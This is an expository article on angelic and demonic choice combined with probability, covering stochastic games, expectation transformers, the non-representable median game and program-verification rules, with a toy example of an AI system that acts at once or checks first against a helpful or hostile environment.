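# Angelic and demonic choice combined with probability: stochastic games and the verification of AI systems

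## States, chance and two kinds of choice

Angelic and demonic choice are two ways of evaluating a branch point in a mathematical model when the branches have no assigned probabilities. The analyst assumes that an angelic choice goes as well as possible for some stated goal, and that a demonic choice goes as badly as possible. Both terms come from the theory of programming, where researchers were using them by 1981. A model that combines both kinds of choice with probabilistic branches is a stochastic game, a type of model that Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953. Engineers analyse such models to find out how reliably a protocol, an energy network or a vehicle controller will work among parties that may not cooperate. With AI systems, it is not obvious at the outset whether the analyst should treat the system itself as helpful or hostile.

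### States and what they are worth

A *state* is everything the model records about a system at one moment, such as the values of a program's variables, the square a robot stands on, or just the fact that a check has finished. When the next state is random, the model has a probability distribution d over states, where d(s) is the probability of moving to state s. These probabilities add up to 1.

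The other ingredient is a function f that gives each state a real number. Such a function goes by the name *expectation*, which can confuse anyone who has studied probability, where an expectation is the average and not the thing averaged. Morgan, in *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, explains it more helpfully as what each state is "worth". The expected value of f under d is then

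Σ d(s) × f(s),

that is, the worth of each state times the probability of landing there, summed over all states.

Probabilities are a special case of expected values. Let f be 1 in every state where nothing has gone wrong and 0 everywhere else. If the system ends in a good state with probability 0.9, the expected value of f is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is the probability of a good ending. A theory of expected values therefore covers questions about the probability of an event. It also needs values between 0 and 1, as McIver and Morgan show with a board game in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*. They put a £1 coin on each winning square. A square from which the player wins half the time has no coin, but it is worth 50p, and this figure is used to work out what the squares before it are worth.

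Until the early 1980s, program logics used conditions that are true or false of a state. If the precondition holds at the start, the program is guaranteed to finish in a state where the postcondition holds. Dexter Kozen let both conditions be real-valued functions of the state. The guarantee is then that, over many runs from the same initial state, the average value of the postcondition at the end is at least the value of the precondition at the start. The older logic is the special case in which the functions take only the values 0 for false and 1 for true.

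Kozen replaced demonic choice with probabilistic choice, so chance was the only source of unpredictability in his programs. McIver and Morgan see this as a drawback, because a specification could no longer leave an option open, and so programmers could not start from a loose specification and develop it into a finished program. Morgan, McIver and others restored demonic choice alongside chance only in the 1990s.

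### Where the two readings came from

A *nondeterministic choice* is a branching in a model to which no probability is attached. The angelic reading of such choices is older than its name. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) traces it to Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, who in 1959 defined finite automata that may have several possible next moves. Such a machine accepts a word if some run succeeds, even if other runs fail. John McCarthy proposed an operator of this sort for a programming language in 1963, and in 1967 Robert Floyd used the idea to write search programs without specifying how to search. To place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Floyd's program picks a row for each column and fails if any queens clash. The program is correct if some sequence of picks works, and a machine can find that sequence separately by backtracking.

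Angelic choice stands for a decision that somebody still has to make well. In *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, the programmer writes a "choose" operator wherever a part of the program does not exist yet. The unfinished program counts as correct if, for every input, some way of filling in the choices leads to a safe run. This setup already has two opposing sides, since the missing code is chosen to keep the program safe and the input is chosen demonically, to make it fail.

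Demonic choice started with a small language that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975. Each command in it has a condition, called a guard, and any command whose guard holds may run. A program for the larger of two numbers can have one command that returns x when x ≥ y and another that returns y when y ≥ x. If the numbers are equal, both guards hold and either command may run. Dijkstra considered a program correct only if every permitted execution gave the right result. He had worked with unreliable machines, on which a program that behaved differently from run to run was a sign of broken hardware, and Apt and Olderog quote him on the "considerable mental resistance" he had to overcome to accept nondeterminacy. A year after publishing the language, he was calling nondeterminacy "the normal situation".

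In a memoir in *Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Apt and Hoare, 2021), Tony Hoare recalled that the breakthrough was realizing that the implementer can choose arbitrarily when two guards hold at once. By Hoare's account, the word "demonic" fits because the proof has to cover even the choices a malicious demon would make. Many people credit Hoare with coining the term, but Apt and Olderog could not trace its first use. The early users they name are Manfred Broy and Martin Wirsing, in 1981.

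Demonic choice in this tradition represents the freedom left to an implementer more than the malice of an enemy. Morgan describes a customer who will be happy with either of two behaviours, and an implementer who picks one "according to his own concerns". *Angelic Processes* (2015) likewise treats demonic choice as deliberate underspecification, part of the contract between users and developers. The customer reasons about the worst case because the implementer is allowed to deliver it. Demonic choice can also express ignorance. McIver and Morgan specify a coin within 1% of fair as a demonic choice between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.49 and one that lands heads with probability 0.51, so the customer can count only on a probability of at least 0.49.

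Once each state has a number, chance gives a weighted average of the numbers for the possible next states, demonic choice gives the minimum and angelic choice gives the maximum. In the full version of McIver and Morgan's board game, each square holds a pile of face-down cards. The player draws a card blind, then rolls a die to select one of the squares listed on the card. From one starting square, a player who always happens to draw the right card wins every time, but the greatest guaranteed probability of winning is 1/2 because the player might draw the wrong card. If the same cards are turned face up and the player can choose among them, the guaranteed probability rises to 1, even though the die is unchanged.

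Current papers differ in which reading they take as the default. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses the minimum, whereas *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses the maximum. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) defines both, as two separate calculations on the same program. Each of these calculations applies a single reading to all the nondeterministic choices. Models that mix angelic and demonic choices are harder to handle, partly because a set of possible distributions no longer captures their meaning.

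### Players, strategies and value

With both kinds of choice present, it helps to think of two players. Max makes the angelic choices and Min the demonic ones. In a *turn-based stochastic game*, as Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, define it, each state belongs to exactly one player. That player picks one of the available actions, and a probability distribution attached to the action then determines the next state. (Shapley's original games had both players moving at the same time, which is a harder case.)

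A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a player's choices. In general it may depend on the whole history of play, and it may itself involve tossing coins. A strategy that looks only at the current state is *memoryless*. Once Max has a strategy σ and Min has a strategy τ, chance is all that remains, and the payoff has an ordinary expected value E(σ, τ). Two numbers are then of interest:

- the largest over σ of the smallest over τ of E(σ, τ), which is what Max can secure even if Min knows Max's strategy in advance;
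- the smallest over τ of the largest over σ of E(σ, τ), which is the level Min can hold Max down to even if Max knows Min's.

The expected payoff Max can guarantee when Max commits to a strategy first never exceeds the one Max can get when Min commits first, because knowing the opponent's strategy does no harm. When the two are equal, the common number is the *value* of the game. They are always equal in a turn-based game that ends after a fixed number of moves, and we can find the value by working back from the final states, taking the maximum at Max's states, the minimum at Min's and a weighted average wherever chance decides. For games that can go on forever, we also need fixed points.

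A game with only one player is a *Markov decision process*. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that people use this model for two different purposes. An analyst studying a security protocol can treat the malicious environment as the player and check that a property holds whatever the player does. The player can also be the navigation system of an autonomous car, in which case the analyst wants to find a good strategy and build it. The model itself does not determine which purpose applies. With two players, the aim is to find a strategy for the controller that guarantees a result against every strategy of the other side, which might represent other road users.

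### An AI system that can act or check

A small invented example has all of these elements. An AI system with a task to do can act at once or check its plan first. The environment (users, other software, the people who handle the output) sees what the system did and then responds well or badly. Whether a failure follows is then a matter of chance. The probabilities of no failure are as follows.

| | Environment responds well | Environment responds badly |
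|---|---|---|
| System acts at once | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| System checks first | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Checking makes failure slightly more likely when the environment responds well, perhaps because of the delay, and much less likely when it responds badly. The expectation under study is 1 for a run without failure and 0 for a run with one. Below, a party is "helpful" if the analyst takes the maximum at its choice, and "hostile" if the analyst takes the minimum. Neither word implies a motive.

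| System | Environment | Calculation | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | helpful | max(max(0.99, 0.80), max(0.98, 0.95)) | 0.99 |
| helpful | hostile | max(min(0.99, 0.80), min(0.98, 0.95)) | 0.95 |
| hostile | helpful | min(max(0.99, 0.80), max(0.98, 0.95)) | 0.98 |
| hostile | hostile | min(min(0.99, 0.80), min(0.98, 0.95)) | 0.80 |
| acts at once half the time | hostile | ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.95 | 0.875 |

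The 0.95 guarantee assumes that the developer can determine what the system does. If the developer makes the system check first, the probability of a clean run is at least 0.95 whatever the environment does. This bound is the value of the game with the system as Max, and checking first is the strategy that guarantees it. If the system does not follow that strategy, the probability may be lower.

With the roles swapped, whoever controls the environment's side, such as a team of operators, can guarantee a probability of at least 0.98 by responding well every time, even if the system tries to cause failures. Against such operators, the most harmful thing the system can do is check first, which makes the probability 0.01 lower than skipping the check would. Against an environment that responds badly, skipping the check is the most harmful choice. Whether an action counts as hostile therefore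 depends on what the other side does next.

People who control neither the system nor the environment, such as bystanders or a regulator, can rely only on the 0.80, because it holds however either one chooses. Like all the other figures, it still depends on the model's four probabilities being right.

The figure of 0.99 is an upper bound, not a guarantee. If the requirement were 0.995, no policy could meet it even with a cooperative environment, and somebody would have to redesign the system. But the bound is a poor guide to action, because reaching 0.99 requires acting at once, which leaves the system at 0.80 if the environment then responds badly.

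In the last row, the system no longer chooses. Its policy is fixed and its actions are a matter of chance, which leaves a Markov decision process with the environment as the only player. Users of this system are guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.875 in any environment, provided that it acts at once half the time. More generally, a system that acts at once with probability p guarantees 0.95 − 0.15p. If testing shows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the guarantee drops to 0.86, by the same reasoning as for the nearly fair coin. An analyst who treated the system as helpful would report 0.95, which implies a worst-case failure rate of 5%, when the true rate at p = 0.5 is 12.5%.

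All five numbers are correct for the same model, but they imply failure rates from 1% to 20%. Saying only that the system avoids failure with probability 0.95 leaves out who must choose well for that to be true. Which of the five should a safety claim report?

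## A three-outcome game that no set of probability distributions describes

A set of probability distributions is enough to describe a model with only angelic or only demonic choice, but it cannot describe a model that mixes the two. A game with three outcomes shows why.

Fix an initial state and a finite set of outcomes. For a distribution μ over the outcomes and a payoff function f, write μ(f) for the expected value of f under μ. The model assigns each f a number F(f), the value of f before play starts. Payoffs may be negative, which keeps the algebra short.

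### One chooser

Suppose first that every choice is demonic. Each way of resolving the choices leaves a distribution over outcomes, and together these distributions form a set K. If Min may toss coins, K is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Take K to be closed as well, so that some member of K always has the smallest expected value. Then

F(f) = min over μ in K of μ(f).

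Scaling every payoff by a ≥ 0 scales F by the same factor: F(af) = aF(f). Min must use a single distribution against f + g, but can use different ones against f and g separately, so F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g). These two properties make F *superlinear*.

The set K can be read back from F:

K = all μ such that μ(f) ≥ F(f) for every f.

Every member of K passes this test, since F(f) is a minimum over K. If a distribution ν lies outside K, a hyperplane separates ν from K, and its coefficients form a payoff function f with ν(f) smaller than μ(f) for every μ in K. So ν(f) < F(f), and ν fails the test.

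For the coin that is within 1% of fair, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.49 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on tails. Holding both bets is worth 1, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 0.98. Conversely, the two values of 0.49 imply that heads and tails each have probability at least 0.49, which recovers the whole range of 0.49 to 0.51 for the probability of heads. The specification named only the two extreme coins, but the recovered range also includes every coin in between. These extra coins never change a minimum, because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic* (Ying, 2003) takes its model of demonic programs from earlier work. In that model, a program's set of possible outcome distributions must be convex, meaning that it includes all weighted averages of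 its members.

Correspondences of this kind predate computer science. In *Predicate Transformers for Extended Probability and Nondeterminism*, Keimel and Plotkin trace them to a 1903 paper by Minkowski on convex bodies in three-dimensional space and credit the version for probabilities on a finite set to a 1981 book by Huber.

Angelic choice is the mirror image of demonic choice. Its function is −F(−f), obtained by changing the sign of every payoff, applying F, and changing the sign of the result. (If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, 1 − F(1 − f) also works.) The minimum over K becomes the maximum over the same K, the inequality reverses, and the result is *sublinear*. With F now denoting the angelic function, the recovery test becomes μ(f) ≤ F(f) for every f. *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2024) pictures each distribution as a straight line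 and the maximum as a convex curve above them. The set can be recovered from the lines that stay below this curve. *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice*, also by Goubault-Larrecq, studies the mirror operation, which swaps angelic and demonic choice and leaves chance unchanged.

Goubault-Larrecq (2026) recalls in *Just Previsions* that the demonic correspondence holds on every topological space, while the angelic one needs a condition on the space, for which local compactness is enough. Both correspondences hold when there are finitely many outcomes.

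The term "sublinear" has two conflicting uses in the literature. Keimel and Plotkin use "superlinear" and "sublinear" as above, following the usual mathematical convention, so a sublinear functional is a maximum. Morgan and McIver (1999), in *An expectation-transformer model for probabilistic temporal logic*, call the demonic property "sublinearity", although their definition uses the superlinear inequality, so a sublinear functional in their sense is a minimum. Ying follows them, and *Theory Transformers*, part of a formalisation for the proof assistant Isabelle, also uses "sublinear" for demonic programs.

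### The median game

Now let both players choose. There are three outcomes, with payoffs a, b and c. Max names two of them, and Min picks one of the two. The value is

M(a, b, c) = max( min(a, b), min(a, c), min(b, c) ).

Max does best by naming the two outcomes with the highest payoffs. Min then picks the lower of these, so the value of the game is the median of the three payoffs. If the payoffs are 2, 9 and 5, Max names the outcomes worth 9 and 5, and Min picks the one worth 5.

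The median satisfies neither of the two inequalities:

| f | g | M(f) + M(g) | M(f + g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | M(1, 1, 0) = 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | M(1, 2, 1) = 1 |

In the first row, the value of the sum is greater than the total value of its parts, so M is not sublinear and cannot be a maximum over a set of distributions. In the second row it is smaller, so M is not superlinear and cannot be a minimum over such a set either.

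The first row can be read as a pair of bets, one on outcome 1 and one on outcome 2. Either bet alone is worthless to Max, because Max has to name a second outcome and Min will pick that one. But a bet that pays on both outcomes is worth 1, since Max can name exactly those two. In the second row, Max can guarantee a win on whichever of the two bets is offered, but has to name a different pair for each.

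Negating the payoffs reverses their order but leaves the middle one in the middle, so −M(−f) = M(f). The game would therefore have the same value if Min named two outcomes and Max picked one of them. In a model with one chooser, this symmetry means that no real choice is left, because a superlinear functional with this symmetry is also sublinear, hence linear, and a single distribution describes it. The median has the same symmetry but is not linear.

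So no distribution passes the recovery test. Suppose that some μ satisfied μ(f) ≥ M(f) for every f. Replacing f with −f gives −μ(f) ≥ M(−f) = −M(f), so μ(f) ≤ M(f) as well. Then M would equal μ and therefore be linear, which it is not. A direct calculation also gives a contradiction. Each of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has value 1, so any two of the three probabilities would have to add up to at least 1. Adding the three conditions counts each probability twice and gives 2 ≥ 3.

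Ying defines the recovery map for arbitrary transformers and notes that the recovered set may be empty, in which case the map is undefined. The recovered set is empty for the median game.

There is no chance in the game so far, and one might suspect that this is the cause of the trouble. So toss a fair coin before play. On heads the players play the median game, and on tails each outcome has probability 1/3. The value is then the average of the median and the mean,

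N(f) = ½ M(f) + ½ mean(f).

The bets (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are now worth 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, while their sum (1, 1, 0) is worth 5/6. The bets (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are worth 5/6 each, or 5/3 together, while their sum (1, 2, 1) is worth only 7/6. Both gaps are 1/2, down from 1. If the players reach the median game with probability λ, both gaps are exactly λ, because the mean contributes nothing to them. The gaps therefore shrink as λ falls, but they disappear only when λ = 0 and the median game is never played. N is also its own mirror image, so the argument against recovery applies to it unchanged.

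### What survives

Losing both inequalities still leaves a good deal of structure. The median, and N as well, have these properties:

- *Monotonicity*: if f(s) ≤ g(s) for every outcome s, then G(f) ≤ G(g).
- *Scaling*: G(af) = aG(f) for every a ≥ 0.
- *Constants*: G(f + c) = G(f) + c for every number c.
- *Non-expansion*: G(f) and G(g) differ by no more than the largest difference between f(s) and g(s).

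The last property follows from the first and third. If d is the largest difference between f and g, then f ≤ g + d, so G(f) ≤ G(g) + d, and the same argument works with f and g exchanged. An analyst who knows every payoff to within 0.01 therefore knows the value to within 0.01, however long the game is. Minimum, maximum and weighted average each have all four properties, and nesting preserves them, so every turn-based game that ends after a fixed number of moves has them.

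The first three properties are also sufficient. Any G that has them is a maximum of minima of expected values:

G satisfies G(f) = max over g of ( min over μ in K(g) of μ(f) ), where K(g) is the set of all μ such that μ(g) ≥ G(g).

Here g ranges over all payoff functions, and K(g) is the set of distributions under which the expected value of g is at least the game's value for g. A picture in the plane is enough for the proof.

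First, each set K(g) is closed, convex and nonempty. It is closed and convex because one linear inequality defines it. It is nonempty because monotonicity and the rule for constants imply that G(g) is at most the largest payoff in g, so K(g) contains the distribution concentrated on an outcome with that payoff.

Next, the right-hand side is at least G(f), because g can be f itself, and every μ in K(f) has μ(f) ≥ G(f) by definition.

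What remains is to show that no other g gives more than G(f). For this it is enough to find, for each g, a distribution μ with μ(g) ≥ G(g) and μ(f) ≤ G(f). By the rule for constants we can shift both payoff functions so that G(f) = G(g) = 0. Suppose that no distribution has both μ(g) ≥ 0 and μ(f) ≤ 0. Plot each outcome s as the point (g(s), −f(s)). As μ ranges over all distributions, the points (μ(g), −μ(f)) fill the polygon that these dots span, and by assumption the polygon misses the quadrant where both coordinates are at least 0. A straight line then separates the polygon from the quadrant with some room to spare. Because the quadrant extends without limit upwards and to the right, the line must have coefficients a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, which means that for some δ > 0

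a g(s) − b f(s) ≤ −δ for every outcome s.

In other words, ag + δ ≤ bf. If we apply G to both sides and use all three properties, we get aG(g) + δ ≤ bG(f). Since G(f) and G(g) are both 0, δ ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. This last step needs scaling because a and b may differ.

The theorem implies that, however many times Max and Min take turns, some two-move game has the same value for every choice of payoffs. In the two-move game, Max picks a set of distributions and Min picks a distribution from it. This game may need an enormous number of sets. By symmetry, we can also let Min move first and write G as a minimum of maxima.

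Goubault-Larrecq proves a much more general result in *Just Previsions*, which defines a *prevision* as a functional that satisfies monotonicity, scaling and a continuity condition. It need not satisfy any rule for constants. On any topological space, every prevision is an infimum of sublinear previsions, and under mild conditions it is also a supremum of superlinear ones. Ying's paper has a related normal form with one angelic step followed by one demonic step, but its angelic step maximises a product instead of the expected value used in the theorem above.

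### Two selves and many families

Economists reached the same formula by studying how people bet when they do not know the odds. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's classic 1989 model, a person has a set of beliefs and values each bet by the worst of them, which is a single minimum. The model implies that people like to hedge, but experiments do not always find this. Many subjects avoid unknown odds when an urn has two colours but seek them when they bet on one colour out of many.

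Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, therefore add a second player. One self, Optimism, picks a set of beliefs from a fixed collection, and then another, Pessimism, picks the worst belief in that set. They prove that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except the one about hedging, which makes the functional superlinear. The remaining axioms correspond closely to the properties above. Monotonicity is the preference for a bet that pays more in every state. Scaling and the rule for constants come from an axiom under which mixing two bets with the same sure prize never reverses the preference between them.

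Their analysis also helps explain why recovery failed. If G is a maximum of minima over several sets, a distribution passes the recovery test exactly when it belongs to every set. In the median game, the sets are the distributions on outcomes 1 and 2, those on 1 and 3, and those on 2 and 3. If we draw the distributions on all three outcomes as a triangle with the outcomes at its corners, these sets are its three sides. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three, so no distribution passes the test.

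Chandrasekher and colleagues describe this sort of overlap in terms of a person's choices. A mixture of bets is a complete hedge if it pays the same amount whatever happens. Every k sets in the collection share a belief exactly when the person never ranks k equally good bets above a complete hedge made from them. The median meets this condition for k = 2 but not for k = 3, because the bets (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are each worth 1, while an equal mixture of the three pays 2/3 for certain.

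Recovery can also fail when the set is not empty. An example in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) has two unknown quantities, b and g, each between 0 and ½. Optimism can fix either b or g at ¼, and Pessimism then chooses the other. One bet has the expected payoff 100(½ + b + g). Whichever unknown Optimism fixes, Pessimism sets the other to 0, so the bet is worth 75. Another bet has the expected payoff 100(½ + 2g). Optimism fixes g, and Pessimism's choice of b does not affect the payoff, so the bet is worth 100. The matching bet on b, with expected payoff 100(½ + 2b), is also worth 100.

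The two sets in this example share only the point b = g = 1/4, so the recovery test returns that point. But there the first bet is worth 100, not 75. The recovered set is a proper set of distributions, but it describes a different and more favourable situation. Superlinearity also fails, because the two bets worth 100 each add up to twice the first bet, which is worth only 150 instead of at least 200. An analyst who applied the recovery procedure to a two-sided model and got a sensible-looking set would have no sign of the error. The safe check is to compute the minimum over the recovered set and compare it with the original values.

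The closed convex set representing a functional is unique when there is one chooser, but with two choosers many families of sets give the same G. The simplest way to change a family without changing G is to add a set that contains an existing one. The minimum over the larger set is at most the minimum over the smaller set, so the addition never affects the maximum. The family in the proof above contains many such redundant sets. For the median, the payoff (1, 1, 0) produces the set of distributions on outcomes 1 and 2, which is the useful set for Max's move of naming that pair. The payoff (1, 0, 0) has value 0, and its K(g) is the set of all distributions, which is redundant because it contains every other set and its minimum is the lowest payoff.

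Other additions are less obvious. If Max chooses between two outcomes, the natural family has two sets, each containing one certain outcome. A third set containing only a fair coin flip between the outcomes contains neither of these sets, but adding it still does not change the game's value, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

Choosing a unique family requires a convention. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, takes the largest family, which contains every closed convex set whose minimum never exceeds G. Goubault-Larrecq does something similar for previsions, and shows that convexity alone is not enough to identify the right families. The extra condition is that Max's largest family consists of the convex sets that intersect every set in Min's largest family, and vice versa. In the median game, both players can use pairs of outcomes, and any two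 pairs drawn from three outcomes overlap.

According to Chandrasekher and colleagues, all the families give the same set of relevant beliefs once one discards the redundant ones and adds the weighted averages of the rest. For the median, this set contains every distribution on three outcomes. That tells us very little about the game, because the set is the same for the game in which Min simply picks an outcome.

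### Committing to a strategy

The value becomes superlinear again once Max's choice is fixed. If Max always names outcomes 1 and 2, the value is min(a, b), which is the minimum expected value over the distributions on those two outcomes. It never exceeds the median, so it is a valid lower bound on what Max could achieve, and recovery works on it.

The drawback is that a strategy suited to one payoff may be poor for another. Naming outcomes 1 and 2 still guarantees 1 for the payoff (1, 1, 0), but for (0, 1, 1) the guarantee falls from 1 to 0.

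Max can spread the risk by naming each of the three pairs with probability 1/3. Each outcome belongs to two of the pairs, so Min can make it happen with probability at most 2/3. Min's best reply is to give probability 2/3 to the lowest payoff and 1/3 to the middle one, and the guarantee is

(2 × lowest + middle) / 3.

This is 1/3 for each of the three bets that pay on two outcomes. It is again superlinear, and the recovered set consists of all distributions that give no outcome a probability above 2/3.

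The same thing happens in any finite turn-based game. Once Max fixes a strategy σ, only Min has choices left. The distributions that Min can bring about form a convex set K(σ), and the minimum expected payoff over this set is a superlinear lower bound on the value, with equality for the payoffs for which σ is optimal. The sets K(σ) for all strategies σ form a family of the kind described in the theorem, so Max's first move in the compressed game amounts to announcing a complete strategy. If Min fixes a strategy instead, the maximum expected payoff that Max can obtain is a sublinear upper bound. For example, if Min picks outcome 1 whenever Max has named it and outcome 2 otherwise, Max can obtain the larger of a and b, which is never below the median.

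Two guarantees can be added if they come from the same committed strategy, because superlinearity ensures that the strategy achieves at least their sum on the combined payoff. This doesn't hold for game values, since Max may need a different strategy to achieve each one. For example, if f measures safety and g measures usefulness, a controller may be able to secure either one but not both.

### A hierarchy of transformers

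So far the initial state has been fixed, but a program can start in many states. Its meaning is an expectation transformer, which maps a payoff on final states to a value for each initial state. Each of the properties above must hold at every initial state.

McIver and Morgan (1996) began to explore the space of transformers that arises when angelic choice joins chance and demonic choice. The full account is McIver and Morgan (2001), *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*, which follows the pattern of earlier work by Ralph-Johan Back and Joakim von Wright on programs without chance. It arranges the transformers in nested levels, constructs each level from the one before, and finds the conditions that characterise each. For programs that always terminate, the levels look like this at a single initial state:

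| Choices in the program | F(f + g) compared with F(f) + F(g) | What F is |
|---|---|---|
| chance only ("deterministic") | equal | the expected value under one distribution |
| chance and demonic | at least as large | a minimum over one convex set |
| chance, demonic and angelic | may be larger or smaller | a maximum of such minima |

In this literature, a program that tosses coins is "deterministic" if its initial state determines the distribution of final states, even if it does not determine the final state itself.

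The rule for constants can fail for programs that may run forever. If a program stops with probability 0.6 and the payoff for never stopping is 0, adding a constant c to every final payoff adds only 0.6c to the value. Ying reports that McIver and Morgan replace the rule with the inequality F(f ⊖ c) ≥ F(f) ⊖ c, where f ⊖ c is the larger of f − c and 0. Together with scaling and the superlinear inequality, this condition characterises the demonic level exactly. Replacing the superlinear inequality with an equation gives the deterministic level.

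At the third level, we must drop the condition that compares F(f + g) with F(f) + F(g). For terminating programs with finitely many states, the theorem above replaces it with monotonicity, scaling and the rule for constants. Monotonicity now has to be a separate condition. At the demonic level, it follows from superlinearity when payoffs are nonnegative, because raising f to a larger g means adding the nonnegative function g − f, which cannot lower the value.

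### Intervals are not games

Another way to combine angelic and demonic readings in one semantics is easy to mistake for a game. Keimel and Plotkin (2017), in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, construct three models of choice with chance. The *lower* model takes the maximum over a set of distributions, the *upper* model takes the minimum, and the *order-convex* model keeps track of both. In their earlier paper, the values in the order-convex case are closed intervals. The lower end is what must happen on average if every choice goes badly, and the upper end is what may happen on average if every choice goes well.

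All three models use a single set of distributions, and an algebraic law explains why that works. Suppose a coin toss leads to x on heads and to a choice between y and z on tails. Under the law, this is the same as choosing at the start between two coins, one leading to x or y and the other to x or z. All the choices can thus move to the start and merge into one choice from one set. Keimel and Plotkin also examine the opposite law, which would move chance to the start. Combined with the other usual laws, it removes all the numerical content.

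With two players, a single set of distributions still cannot describe the game, because it does not record which player makes each choice. In the median game, the players can reach any outcome by cooperating, and any distribution over outcomes if they may also toss coins. The interval of expected payoffs therefore runs from the lowest payoff to the highest. It is the same if Max or Min picks the outcome alone. For the payoffs 0, 0.5 and 1, the interval is [0, 1] in all three games, but the value is 0.5 in the median game, 1 when Max picks and 0 when Min picks.

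*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) describes a tradition, going back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, in which a decision maker gives weight α to the worst expected value over a set of probability distributions and weight 1 − α to the best. No choice of α and the set produces the median either. The bet (1, 0, 0) has median 0, so if α is less than 1, the largest probability of outcome 1 in the set must be 0. The same holds for the other two outcomes, and then the probabilities cannot add up to 1. If α equals 1, the rule gives the minimum expected value, which the second row of the table for the median game has already excluded.

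That paper's own proposal keeps the optimistic and pessimistic assessments separate and ranks one option above another only if both agree. Many pairs of options therefore have no ranking. For example, the proposal does not rank a certain payoff of 0.5 against the median game with payoffs 0, 0.5 and 1, although the two are worth the same to someone who plays the game as Max.

For the AI system that can act at once or check first, the interval is [0.80, 0.99]. Its ends are the values when the system and environment are both hostile and when they are both helpful. The two mixed cases have values 0.95 and 0.98, but these values can't be determined from the interval, nor can which of them belongs to a helpful system.

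## Programs that mix coin flips with helpful and hostile choices

The text of a program fixes the order in which chance, Max and Min move, so an analyst can work out the value of the game from the text, one construct at a time. Let C and D be programs and f an expectation on final states. Write wp(C, f) for the function that gives each initial state the value of f after C has run. (The letters stand for "weakest preexpectation", the usual name for what the expectation transformer of C returns.) A small language needs only these rules:

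| Program | wp(program, f) |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | f |
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
| C; D | wp(C, wp(D, f)) |
| if b then C else D | wp(C, f) in states where b holds, wp(D, f) elsewhere |
| C with probability p, else D | p × wp(C, f) + (1 − p) × wp(D, f) |
| Min picks C or D | the smaller of wp(C, f) and wp(D, f) |
| Max picks C or D | the larger of wp(C, f) and wp(D, f) |
| while b do C | the least X that equals wp(C, X) where b holds and f elsewhere |

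The calculation runs backwards from the end of the program. Suppose a player sets y to 1 or 4, a fair coin then adds 2 or 4 to y, and the payoff is the final y. Just before the toss, the expected payoff is y + 3. Min would therefore set y to 1, giving the program a value of 4, while Max would set y to 4, giving it a value of 7.

*Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) gives all of these rules except the one for Max. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023), the source of the example, gives two versions of the rules, one with only minima and one with only maxima. The language HeyVL, described in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (2023), has both minima and maxima, and each choice statement is marked as minimizing or maximizing. HeyVL also has statements that let Min or Max pick any value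 for a variable, as *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) explains.

### The guessing program

In the guessing program, b is a bit, Max sets g to 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1 if g = b at the end and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program sets b first, either by a coin flip or by Min's choice. Max's guess g is then the last statement, and its value is the larger of the payoffs with g = 0 and g = 1. One of these is 1 whatever b is, so the program has value 1 in both cases.

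If Max guesses first and a fair coin then sets b, either guess is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the program is worth ½. If Min sets b after the guess, either guess is worth min(1, 0) = 0, so the program is worth 0.

McIver and Morgan do the same calculation with a hostile guesser. A coin lands heads with probability p, Min sets a second coin, and the payoff is 1 if the two match. If Min moves before the toss, the value is the smaller of p and 1 − p, because Min's best move is to pick the less likely face. If Min moves after the toss, the value is 0 because, as they point out, Min then knows how the coin landed. There is no way to hide the result under these rules, because they compute the value of a choice separately for every state, so the player can respond to every variable in the program.

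The order of choices does not always matter this much. The AI system that can act or check has a value of 0.95 against a hostile environment, even if the environment commits first. The system would then act at once after a good response, for a value of 0.99, and check after a bad one, for 0.95, so the environment would pick the bad response.

Assuming that a hostile guesser can see the results of earlier coin flips is at least cautious. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) treats the guesser as an attacker trying to guess a secret. An attacker who picks before the fair coin lands matches it with probability exactly ½, while one who picks afterwards can match it with any probability from 0 to 1. If the real attacker cannot read the secret, modelling the guess after the flip leads to a false alarm.

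With a helpful chooser, the error goes the other way, because an angelic choice assumes a chooser who sees everything so far, including things that no real chooser could see. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three curtains, a host who knows where the prize is opens another curtain that hides nothing, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining one. Batz and colleagues have Max decide whether to switch in the first statement, before the program places the prize, and the greatest probability of winning is 2/3. If Max decided after the host opens a curtain, as the real contestant does, a variable would already hold the location of the prize. Max would then switch exactly when the first pick was wrong, and the rules would give a winning probability of 1.

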